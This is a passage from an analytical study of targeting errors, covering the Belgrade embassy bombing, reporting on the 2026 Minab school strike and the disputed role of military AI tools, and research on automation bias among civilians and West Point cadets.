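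Checking the maps could not have corrected the mistake because none of the three showed the embassy at its new site. The first dated from 1989, before China moved its embassy to New Belgrade in 1996. The second, a commercial map from 1996, did not mark the embassy. The third, a US government map from 1997, showed the embassy at its old site and an unidentified building at the new one.

Staff then checked the coordinates against several databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected places nearby. All the databases that listed the Chinese embassy still had it at its old address, about four miles away. The embassy's address was out of date, whereas the directorate's location had been wrong from the start. The bombing required both errors, since a current address for the embassy would have shown staff that they had the wrong location for the target.

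Pickering explained that so many databases agreed because staff had not built the target databases and the no-strike list independently, so the old address was copied from one to another. The correct address was in the Belgrade telephone book, the diplomatic list and a 1997 report, and American officials had visited the new embassy. The people who maintained the targeting databases had not entered any of this because they gave priority to military sites that could threaten American forces.

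Later reviewers added little new information. CIA staff considered the target at three meetings without asking how the officer had located it, and the package sent to the military contained no warning that the position was an estimate. Reviewers at European Command compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those that a government mapping analyst had put in a database, which Tenet called "a circular process". John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, testified at the same hearing that reviewers at the approval stage asked whether the target was legitimate and how to limit the damage, but did not normally ask whether the coordinates were right. The staff who estimated collateral damage did notice a sports facility nearby, and they had the bomber attack at midnight so that the facility would be empty.

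Reviewers also relied too much on one another. Tenet told the committee, "Everybody assumed someone else would validate it," and admitted that he would have approved the package himself. Pickering said staff trusted the procedure because it had located so many earlier targets correctly. Hamre put its success rate at 99.9%, which fits one known mislocation among roughly 900 targets. That rate can reflect only known errors. China was certain to complain about its embassy, but if the procedure had pointed to an empty office instead, the error might never have become public.

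### The officer who had doubts

One intelligence officer suspected that the building was the wrong one. He had no part in choosing the target and heard about it by chance, but he remembered information from a few years earlier that put the directorate a block away. According to *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*, a summary of the newspaper's findings by the media watchdog FAIR, he first called an official at the mapping agency, who tried but failed to arrange a meeting with the officer who had nominated the target. The agency later sent him six more images, which convinced him that the building was not the directorate.

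On 4 May he telephoned the officer responsible for the target at the task force in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found more information that supported his view, but he left for training on 6 May without passing it on. He did not yet know that the directorate was on the strike list. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the attack was planned for that night. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to, and a second officer in Naples told him the bomber was already on its way.

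The two sides remembered the last call differently. The staff in Naples said they understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. Hamre testified that the headquarters had the authority to stop the strike, and that officers had stopped others during the campaign when late information raised a problem. In this case, nobody realised there was a reason to stop it. The Independent reported that the CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers, and that Tenet commended the officer who had raised the doubts.

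The intelligence officer who questioned the target never suspected that the building was an embassy. Showing that it was not the directorate, the intended target, would have been enough to stop the strike. He could see that it wasn't because he had information from outside the target package, while the official reviewers were checking the package against databases with the same gaps.

China rejected the American explanation. A Chinese official quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2000) said that nobody could have confused the embassy with the directorate, because the two looked nothing alike and the embassy was distinctively marked and appeared on American maps. Pickering said that satellite images showed no flags or seals and that the maps staff used did not show the embassy at its right address, although he conceded that officials had since found maps that did. Most of the evidence comes from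 the government that dropped the bombs. The House committee's staff interviewed the officers separately and read the original targeting documents, and the committee's chairman, Porter Goss, said that no one involved had believed the target was the embassy. This check was useful, but it still relied on witnesses and documents from the agencies under investigation.

### When added software brings independent evidence

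A program that examines this morning's satellite image need not repeat a mistake in a 2019 file, because it uses evidence that the file's readers don't have. It can also check thousands of sites, which people cannot. Tenet proposed that officials who had served in a city look at each target there and sign off on what the building was. Hamre pointed out that the United States had processed 2,000 strikes a night in the 1991 Gulf War, too many for that kind of review, though he agreed that people who knew a city should help compile its no-strike list. Tenet's proposal also depends on having had staff in the city recently.

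Software adds independent evidence if its result comes from an observation that does not depend on the target record, and if it is no more likely to fail on buildings with wrong records than on others. Engineers can test the first condition by changing the label in a copy of the record from "barracks" to "clinic" and running the program again on the same image. If the program now reports a clinic, it used the label.

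A program that never opens the old database may still depend on it through its training. If engineers trained an image classifier on photographs labelled from that database, some of the buildings labelled "barracks" were former barracks that now housed schools and clinics. The classifier may then mistake similar buildings elsewhere for barracks, even though it never opens their records. Even classifiers trained in different ways share a weakness if they read the same blurred image.

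The evidence must also help distinguish a correct record from a wrong one. The satellite images of the Belgrade embassy were independent of the faulty databases, but they showed an unmarked office building, which a procurement directorate could also look like. If nine in ten buildings of each kind look like plain offices from above, seeing a plain office does not change the odds of it being an embassy. Staff nevertheless treated the absence of flags and seals as a sign that no embassy was there. For the clinic, images of patients at the door on several mornings would be more informative than a sharper picture of the roof.

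A program that meets these conditions can help more than another review of the file. In the example with 20 wrong records and β at 0.3, about 6 wrong records remain after two reviews. A third reader of the same folder would still leave about 6, while a program that works from fresh images and catches half of them would leave about 3.

Someone still has to compare the new evidence with the old. After Belgrade, Hamre said that folders for targets in cities would have to state how analysts had found the location and how confident they were in it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff now rank the sources from which staff may derive a target's position. These measures deal with the mistake about the directorate's address, but they would not catch a clinic listed as "barracks" at the correct coordinates unless the folder also gave the date and source of the evidence for the building's use.

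## The school strike at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in south-eastern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. The school's target record was apparently out of date, like the clinic's in the earlier example. US databases still listed the building as part of a naval base belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces separate from the regular military.

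Satellite images, videos and lists of the dead show what happened to the school, but almost everything known about how it got on a target list comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### How part of a base became a school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays a CNN report. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* adds that a playground and sports markings were also visible years before the strike.

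The school kept its ties to the Guard. AP (2026) describes it as one of more than 30 schools of the same name that serve families close to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers at the base next door, and others came from the town. An analyst watching the gate could have seen Guard officers arrive every morning and mistaken this for military traffic. But anyone who searched for the school online could have found it, as Reuters showed in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, republished by The Business Standard.

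An intelligence analyst reportedly noticed the change in 2019 and noted it in a digital tool that had no link to MIDB, the main US target database. Accounts differ on what the note said. In The Decoder's summary, the analyst flagged changes at the site. An official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school. Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the analyst had raised concerns about the military label. The difference matters because a note identifying the building as a school should have been enough to take it off a target list, while a note about a new fence would have given later reviewers a reason to look again. According to AP's source, the finding did not spread widely enough among the intelligence and military staffs, and the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

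Staff reviewed the site several times without changing its record. Kaine writes that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". If he is using "revalidated" in its doctrinal sense, this is unsurprising, because a Guard naval facility would normally pass validation. Only vetting would have tested whether the building was such a facility. A former senior intelligence official, quoted in reporting that The Decoder summarises, thought it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command requested it. If it did, the failure is harder to explain, since the intelligence agencies would have examined the claim that the building was a Guard facility and accepted it.

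The reports also differ on the age of the evidence. CNN's sources said the data on the Guard facility was more than ten years old, so it may date from before the fence. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, says the imagery was seven years old. A clear image from 2019 would have shown the fence and the second entrance. If planners had that image, they mainly needed someone to look at it without assuming that it showed a naval facility. Both reports could be right if staff had attached a 2019 image to an older description.

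Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the agency had concentrated on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles. When President Trump made the navy a leading target of the war, commanders needed records that analysts had had little reason to update.

### The morning of 28 February

The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. Staff in Minab phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. Airwars (2026), which compiled survivors' accounts, reports that many bereaved parents said the strike came half an hour or less after the first call. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11:16.

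Live video of the gate in those last minutes would have shown parents arriving, but a ship or submarine crew firing a Tomahawk cruise missile has no such view.

Missile counts differ partly because they cover different areas. The Business Standard reports signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, including the one at the school. AP counts at least five damaged buildings in the compound. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites Bloomberg, which was told by officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation that two Tomahawks hit the school. Airwars records at least two missiles, but counts the pharmacy next door as part of the same target. A spokesman for Iran's education ministry said there were three strikes. AP could not verify any figure for the school.

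The witnesses also disagree about the time between the two explosions. The teacher said the second missile came less than a minute after the first. A Red Crescent doctor said the principal had time to move pupils into the prayer room and telephone parents before the second explosion hit that room.

The death tolls vary more widely. The table includes two early American reports, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) and an NPR story carried by WYSU (2026).

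| Source | Dead | Children among the dead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media, soon after the strike | 168 | Not given separately |
| Iranian state media, as CNN quotes it | 182 | 168 |
| The Intercept, March | At least 175 | Most |
| WYSU, March | At least 165 | Many |

The best-supported death toll is between 156 and 168. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name. The prosecutor, who revised the official figure down from 168, listed victims by category and included a six-month-old fetus. The figure of 182 adds 14 teachers to 168 children, possibly because someone mistook an early total for the number of children. It doesn't fit the two detailed counts, which both list 26 school staff. Airwars also estimates that 95 to 111 people were injured.

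The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. In June Trump said, "I don't think it was us." In July he allowed that old intelligence or a mistake might have led to the strike, but suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments could be AI-generated. But according to The Washington Post (2026), video shows a Tomahawk hitting the compound, and neither Iran nor Israel has that missile. CBS News' *Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike* cites sources who said Israel was not operating in the area. Airwars notes that the US military itself said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the Guard base. This evidence is enough to treat American responsibility as settled. CBS also reports that a preliminary US assessment found no intent to hit a school.

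### The dispute over AI's part

In March the press asked whether software had chosen the school. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) attributes the suspicion of Claude to the strike coming days after Anthropic's public quarrel with the Pentagon. Five people told The Washington Post that American and Israeli forces were both using Maven. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The Decoder later repeated earlier reports that Claude had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but even if it did, the school was not necessarily one of them.

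The New York Times reported early on that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. It also wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. This doesn't quite settle whether AI was to blame, because a program that draws an officer's attention to one compound among thousands has influenced the choice, even though the officer creates the target.

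Others blamed the people who keep and check the records. By 11 March, sources had told Reuters that old data might explain the strike (Ali and Stewart, 2026, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*). Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. In April, Crootof, a law professor, argued that bad data had probably led to the strike and that the Pentagon's process for selecting targets was at fault whether or not it included AI. She added that AI can spread bad data faster and make people too confident in it. Bloomberg later reported that staff had skipped a check because they thought the software had done it. If so, Crootof's distinction between the process and the technology is harder to maintain.

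Attention shifted to commanders in July, when CNN reported that senior officers had bypassed the target-development platform's alerts about old intelligence. CNN's sources said that bypassing the alerts contributed directly to the strike, and one said that officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened. By the sources' account, the software gave a useful warning that the data was old, but it did not identify the building as a school. It is unclear whether a commander saw an alert for this particular site or dismissed hundreds of alerts together, which would have meant accepting a general risk without considering any individual building.

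In September Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI was one of the causes of the strike. According to officials cited by the Hindustan Times, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, because they expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. The fault was therefore that staff took the absence of a warning to mean the intelligence was sound. The officials did not say that Maven had labelled the school a military site or recommended attacking it.

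News outlets have changed the phrase in repeating it. The Hindustan Times begins its article by saying that the United States "relied heavily" on AI in preparing the strike, which is vague. The Straits Times' version of a later Bloomberg report, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, opens with an AI-generated summary that changes "over-reliance" to "over-use", which suggests that the remedy is to use less AI. But by the officials' explanation, staff could have avoided the mistake by checking the dates themselves, without using Maven any less.

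Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, which is compatible with the reported finding. If Maven wasn't designed to check the age of intelligence, it did not malfunction when it showed no warning. It is not known whether anyone had told the staff what Maven did and didn't check.

The CNN and Bloomberg accounts seem to conflict, because in one, officers ignored warnings, and in the other, staff waited for warnings that never came. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in one program and staff later viewed the same targets in another. The alerts would then have been lost between the two programs, much as the analyst's caveat was lost in the barracks example. The accounts are harder to reconcile if the target-development platform was Maven itself, and CNN's sources did not say whether it was.

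### What is established and what is not

| Claim | Standing | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fence separated the school from the base by 2016 | Established | Satellite images |
| American missiles hit the school | Established, without a formal US admission | Video, satellite images and the US statement about nearby strikes |
| US forces used Maven in the campaign | Established | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, quoted by name in Breaking Defense; five unnamed people told The Washington Post the same |
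| An analyst noted the change in 2019 | Reported from unnamed officials | AP and the Los Angeles Times; CNN describes a similar finding |
| Reviewers left the record unchanged | Reported from unnamed officials | The Los Angeles Times; Kaine repeats the claim |
| Commanders bypassed alerts about old data | Reported from unnamed officials | Three CNN sources, two of whom gave haste as the reason |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old data | Reported from unnamed officials | Bloomberg |
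| Maven or Claude proposed or ranked the school as a target | Unknown | No public evidence about this building |
| Intelligence agencies vetted the target before the war | Unknown | Central Command reviewed targets, but the kind of review is unclear |
| Anyone checked the site against a current no-strike list | Unknown | A former Pentagon official told AP the list was out of date |

In the middle group, the 2019 finding is more credible than the claim about over-reliance, because several news organisations reported the finding and only Bloomberg reported the claim. But the reporters may have spoken to the same few officials, or to officials who had read the same draft report. If so, their agreement adds little evidence, just as agreement between copied target records adds little.

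### Which failures needed AI

Without AI, the record would still have gone out of date when the fence went up. The analyst's note would still have been in the wrong tool, and reviewers could still have approved the old description, as they did before the Belgrade bombing. Commanders could also have ignored the alerts, which a simple program can produce by comparing two dates. According to Kaine's letter, the school remained on the target list "for years". If so, nobody needed Claude or Maven to find it, because it was on the list before the war began.

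AI more plausibly affected how much time and attention each target received. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time available to finalise targets. People gave that order, and software made it easier to carry out. Software was not strictly necessary for an assault on this scale, since the United States processed 2,000 strikes a night in 1991. But if software lets a small staff do the work of a large one, fewer people handle each target, and it is less likely that one of them knows the place. The number of people who worked on the Minab target is not public.

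Of the reported failures, only the expectation that Maven would flag old data depends on software of this kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer without such software checks the dates on 80% of records by hand and so catches 80% of the stale ones. She then gets a program that she believes will flag every stale record, and she checks only 30% of the records it leaves unflagged.

| Stale records the program flags | Stale records caught in all |
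| --- | --- |
| None | 30% |
| Half | 65% |
| Nine in ten | 93% |

In this example, the program has to flag about 71% of the stale records to bring her back to the 80% she caught without it. If it flagged half and she kept checking as carefully as before, together they would catch 90%. A program that does not check dates at all can therefore do the most harm if staff think it checks them. Palantir's statement suggests this may have been the situation at Central Command, but it is unknown whether staff there checked less carefully or, if so, by how much.

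Better software might also have prevented the strike, for example by comparing the target record with the school's website and flagging the site for an analyst to review. On present evidence, the error began in records that people kept, and the strike could well have happened without AI. The best-supported criticism of AI is that relying on it led some staff to skip a check, but the public evidence for this comes from anonymous officials and one news organisation.

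### The investigation and the unreleased report

Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. According to Cohen, the first two stages of the battle damage assessment also indicated US responsibility within a week. In March the Pentagon opened a formal investigation and assigned it to a general from outside Central Command. WYSU reported that investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike.

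The general, whose name the Pentagon has not released, submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress. Central Command has held it since. A US official told CNN that the command needed to investigate further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

As of early July, commanders had not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all relevant images and other intelligence. CNN's sources called the omission unprecedented for a strike of this importance. One said leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of the previous year, when a third-stage DIA assessment undercut Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites and the agency's director later lost his job.

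The US official gave a different reason, saying that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the inquiry needed people from outside the agencies involved in the strike. This concern has some merit, since the DIA maintains the database that held the wrong record. But another source said that both reviews could have run at once, and that the DIA's would have supplied evidence without deciding who was at fault. Central Command also restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran had little chance to learn from the interviews.

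Members of Congress were complaining about the delay by May. At a hearing that month, Representative Adam Smith told Admiral Brad Cooper that the military used to acknowledge such mistakes quickly, even when it needed longer to work out how to prevent them, according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*. On 13 July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In his letter of 24 July, Kaine asked who still had to sign off on the report and why the school had stayed on the target list, and set a deadline of 14 August for answers. Most of the pressure has come from Democrats, but Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the armed services and intelligence committees, told AP that Congress had not received enough information.

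In October The Straits Times reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, although nobody had made a final decision. Officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but a Pentagon spokesperson still called it ongoing.

That difference affects one of the two measures in Congress. The House Armed Services Committee's defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completion, so the 30 days do not begin while the Pentagon says the investigation is unfinished. The provision would not require the Pentagon to publish the report. The Senate's draft would seek to compel the release of the Minab report and other investigations into civilian harm. Neither provision was law in mid-October, when negotiators were still working on a final bill, and their status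 since then is unclear.

Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, which will let them open their own investigations and restrict the Pentagon's funding once the new Congress meets in January 2027. Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said the committee's top priority would be vigorous oversight of the Pentagon, according to AFP's *Democrats set sights on Hegseth as Iran war fuels post-election pressure*. On 22 November 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site relaying The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike. No public copy of the report had appeared by 4 December 2026.

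## Relying on a recommendation too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, despite available evidence that the machine is wrong. An officer makes an error of commission if she approves an attack on a building that software labelled a barracks, even though the photograph beside the label shows patients at the door. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a problem because the software gave no warning. Central Command staff reportedly made this second error before the Minab strike, when they expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

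Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's output when it is right. If the software correctly labels the building a clinic but the officer dismisses the label because the program mistook tractors for trucks last winter, the clinic stays on the target list.

An officer can make a wrong decision without relying on a recommendation too much or too little. If her only evidence is a wrong label, she has no reason to doubt it, and more vigilance would not help her. A single mistake also proves little. Suppose a program is right 95% of the time and the officer, working alone, is right 80% of the time. She should follow the program unless she has a particular reason to doubt it, and she would still be wrong about one time in twenty. To show that she relied on it too much, an investigator must show that she had contrary evidence, or compare many of her decisions with the program's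 record.

Automation bias can occur without AI. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe how a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 British sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices. People who trusted the system found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the computer was wrong.

### Why people stop checking

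Checking takes effort. An analyst can accept a label in two seconds, while comparing the image with older ones may take five minutes.

A reliable program gives an analyst little reason to check its output carefully. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving a program may therefore help the team less than its engineers expect. Suppose a program mislabels 10 of 1,000 buildings and a wary analyst catches 8 of the errors, leaving 2. Engineers then reduce the errors to 3. If the analyst relaxes because she sees so few mistakes, and catches only one in five, an average of 2.4 wrong labels get through, slightly more than before.

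When several people share a decision, each may assume that somebody else has checked it, as officials did before the Belgrade bombing. If software is involved, they may assume that it has done the checking. An officer may also let a recommendation stand for fear of being blamed for wrongly overruling it. In research that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite, people judged harmful inaction less harshly than equally harmful action. This finding applies less clearly to targeting, because approving a strike is also an action.

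Time pressure makes outputs harder to check. Commanders who want faster decisions may hand more of the work to software they know makes errors. If a headquarters orders its staff to accept outputs they have no time to examine, the fault lies mainly with the order, not with the psychology of the staff who obey it.

Over time, people can lose the skill they need to check a recommendation. In 2009, the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 shut off when ice disrupted the speed readings, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. Some analysts worried afterwards that automation had left pilots with too little practice at flying by hand. Similarly, an analyst who no longer identifies vehicles by eye may become worse at noticing a wrong label.

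### The aircraft experiment in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

Participants first did five practice rounds without a time limit and learned after each whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most of these rounds, they then got advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied who gave the advice, whether that source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.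 In about one round in nine, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The main finding is that this rate varied with their knowledge, familiarity and experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that, in rounds with AI advice, people with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time, those with a middling level 25%, and those with the most 16%. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

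The upper end of that curve is uncertain because only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions on AI correctly. Switching is also a poor measure of automation bias, since it includes people who used the advice to correct a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a source described as thoroughly tested. People who got every practice round right switched in 18% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right, so at least some of the switching was sensible.

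### West Point cadets and comparable civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed it for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

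The cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians, but the paper gives two sets of figures:

| Where the rates appear | Civilians | Cadets | Cadets' rate divided by civilians' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptive tables | 23% | 14% | 0.61 |
| Text | 11.6% | 6.5% | 0.56 |

The rates in the text are about half those in the tables. The text may cover only some of the changes, such as those made in the easy rounds or those that followed the advice, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. In both sets, the cadets' rate is roughly three-fifths of the civilians', so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rates themselves.

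Cadets paid more attention than civilians did to how the researchers described the source. According to the figures in the text, cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the source was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets match their trust to a system's proven quality. In the experiment, however, the "extensively tested" source was no more likely to be right. Relying on such descriptions would help cadets if their headquarters described its software honestly, but could mislead them if a supplier exaggerated its testing.

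To measure over-reliance itself, the researchers looked only at the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide. In the harder rounds, one of the identifying features could be completely hidden. These are the results for the easier rounds with AI advice:

| | Civilians | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice ("automation bias") | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
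| Did not switch to right advice ("algorithm aversion") | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The percentages are apparently shares of all these rounds, including rounds when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about twice as high. After adjusting for differences such as age, trust in AI and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate that civilians followed wrong advice 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. The cadets clearly did better, even though their margin of error is wide (4.4% to 12.1%) because they followed wrong advice in only 20 answers.

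The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. A cadet who had already given the right answer and then received right advice had nothing to switch, yet the researchers probably counted that cadet as rejecting it. With 702 civilians, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, the expected total is 1,560, close to the 1,592 in the table, so the table seems to include every easy round with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the participant. If so, the 45% consists mostly of cases where participants already agreed with the advice, and it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that aversion was much more common than automation bias.

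A rough correction is possible if we assume that the advice was right in half the rounds and that participants' first answers were wrong as often as in practice (48% of the time for civilians and 23% for cadets). On those assumptions, about 382 civilian answers and 59 cadet answers were wrong and received right advice. Civilians accepted the advice in about 78 of these cases, or 20%, and cadets in about 29, or half. By the same method, civilians abandoned a right answer when given wrong advice about 35% of the time, and cadets about 10%.

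On these estimates, cadets were better at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice. The estimates are uncertain because participants probably made more mistakes under time pressure than in practice, and the cadet numbers are small. The researchers could settle the matter by counting only the rounds where the advice contradicted a participant's first answer.

### From cadets to officers in combat

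It is unclear why the cadets did better. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and more of them were studying science or engineering. The cadets all attended one American academy and took part in 2025, while the civilians came from nine countries and took part three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. Military training may explain some of the gap, but the experiment had no group of similar cadets without that training. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove its effect.

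A survey also leaves out much of what might make an officer rely too heavily on software. No one dies if a cadet gets a picture wrong, and no superior is waiting for the next target. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish, so they could not form the habits that develop over months with a system that is nearly always right. The advice was wrong about half the time by design, and staying alert under those conditions is very different from noticing one bad label in several hundred.

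The experiment did not test errors of omission like the one reported before the Minab strike. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the researchers could not learn whether people would miss a mistake when the software gave no warning.

The cadets could also compare the aircraft with an on-screen guide, which a commander who reads "Barracks. Three sources" does not have. The 8.3% is therefore not an estimate of how often officers would approve a wrong target. Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests with sergeants, mid-career officers and other services, and suggest laboratory experiments with whole teams.

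### The Patriot and the Vincennes

The Patriot, a US Army air-defence system, can track aircraft and missiles and fire at them automatically, or leave the decision to fire to an operator. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units killed three people when they shot down two allied aircraft, one of them a British Tornado. In some of that year's Patriot incidents, an operator using a semi-automatic mode confirmed an attack on an aircraft that the system had misidentified.

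The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot missile system's performance in 2005. The board found a series of human and machine failures and criticised the Patriot's operating rules, displays and software, according to the 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues. Army guidance made automatic mode the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics also said that training relied on "rote drills" and gave crews too little practice in judgement. The Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War may have made crews even more willing to trust it.

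Researchers often cite the Patriot missile system as a case of automation bias, but whether it was one depends on what the operators could see. If the screen showed only a wrong identification, a vigilant operator might have fired too. Criticism of the training suggests that crews did not look for contrary evidence, but given the criticism of the displays, they might not have found it even if they had looked.

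Writers on automation often contrast the Patriot with Aegis, the system aboard the US Navy cruiser Vincennes. On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. Both the 2024 brief and the West Point paper state that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The West Point paper adds that the crew rejected that identification, and calls this an example of algorithm aversion.

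The Navy's inquiry supports only part of this account. In an endorsement included in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the sensor data was accurate, but that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. People had to make that judgement, so Aegis gave the crew no civilian identification to reject.

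The crew misreported accurate data about the airliner's altitude. The plane was climbing, but when it was between 15 and 12 miles away, one crew member began reporting that it was descending. Three others agreed, although it is unclear whether they reached that view independently. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first of these reports, the captain decided to fire. Investigators never fully explained the mistake. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that besides stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

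The crew also relied on a misleading machine reading. The operator of a transponder console saw a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. He had set the console to query the area around Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airfield, and it kept querying that area as the airliner flew away. The console may therefore have picked up another aircraft. One officer suggested the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label.

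So within a few minutes, the crew misread one correct output and accepted a misleading one. The inquiry's account fits confusion under stress better than distrust of the machine, so the Vincennes is a weak example of algorithm aversion.

The chairman thought neither error had decided the outcome, because the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, the aircraft was flying towards it without answering its warnings, and the captain had less than five minutes to decide. But he was a senior officer defending the crew, and he placed most of the blame on Iran. His narrower, technical claim about what Aegis could do is a better reason to correct the later accounts.

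The Army had left more of the identification to its machine than the Navy, which relied more on its sailors. Two disasters are not enough to show which arrangement is safer without also knowing how many aircraft the crews identified correctly under each.

### Too little weight and too little effort

People can also misjudge good advice outside combat. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked online participants to decide whether statements were true or false. Participants saw an AI model's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, and could search the web before giving their own estimate. The AI's estimates were calibrated, so about 90% of the statements it rated 90% likely to be true were true.

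When the AI was confident, participants would have been right more often if they had accepted its answer. They gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the quality of their own evidence, and distrust of the AI played little part.

Suppose the AI rates a statement 90% likely to be true, or odds of 9 to 1. A participant then finds a web page that favours "false" by 2 to 1. The combined odds are 9 to 2, an 82% chance that the statement is true. If the participant instead treats the page as favouring "false" by 12 to 1, the odds become 9 to 12, or 43%, and the answer changes to "false". The participant has given the AI's figure its proper weight but has given the web page too much.

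Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, although this made their own evidence only slightly less accurate. The two findings are compatible, because people can do less research and still be too sure of what they find. An officer might look at a photograph for only ten seconds because the software shows 98% confidence, then overrule the software based on that glance. Advice to trust the software less would make overruling it on weak evidence more likely. It would be better to ask the officer to look longer and to judge how much the photograph shows.

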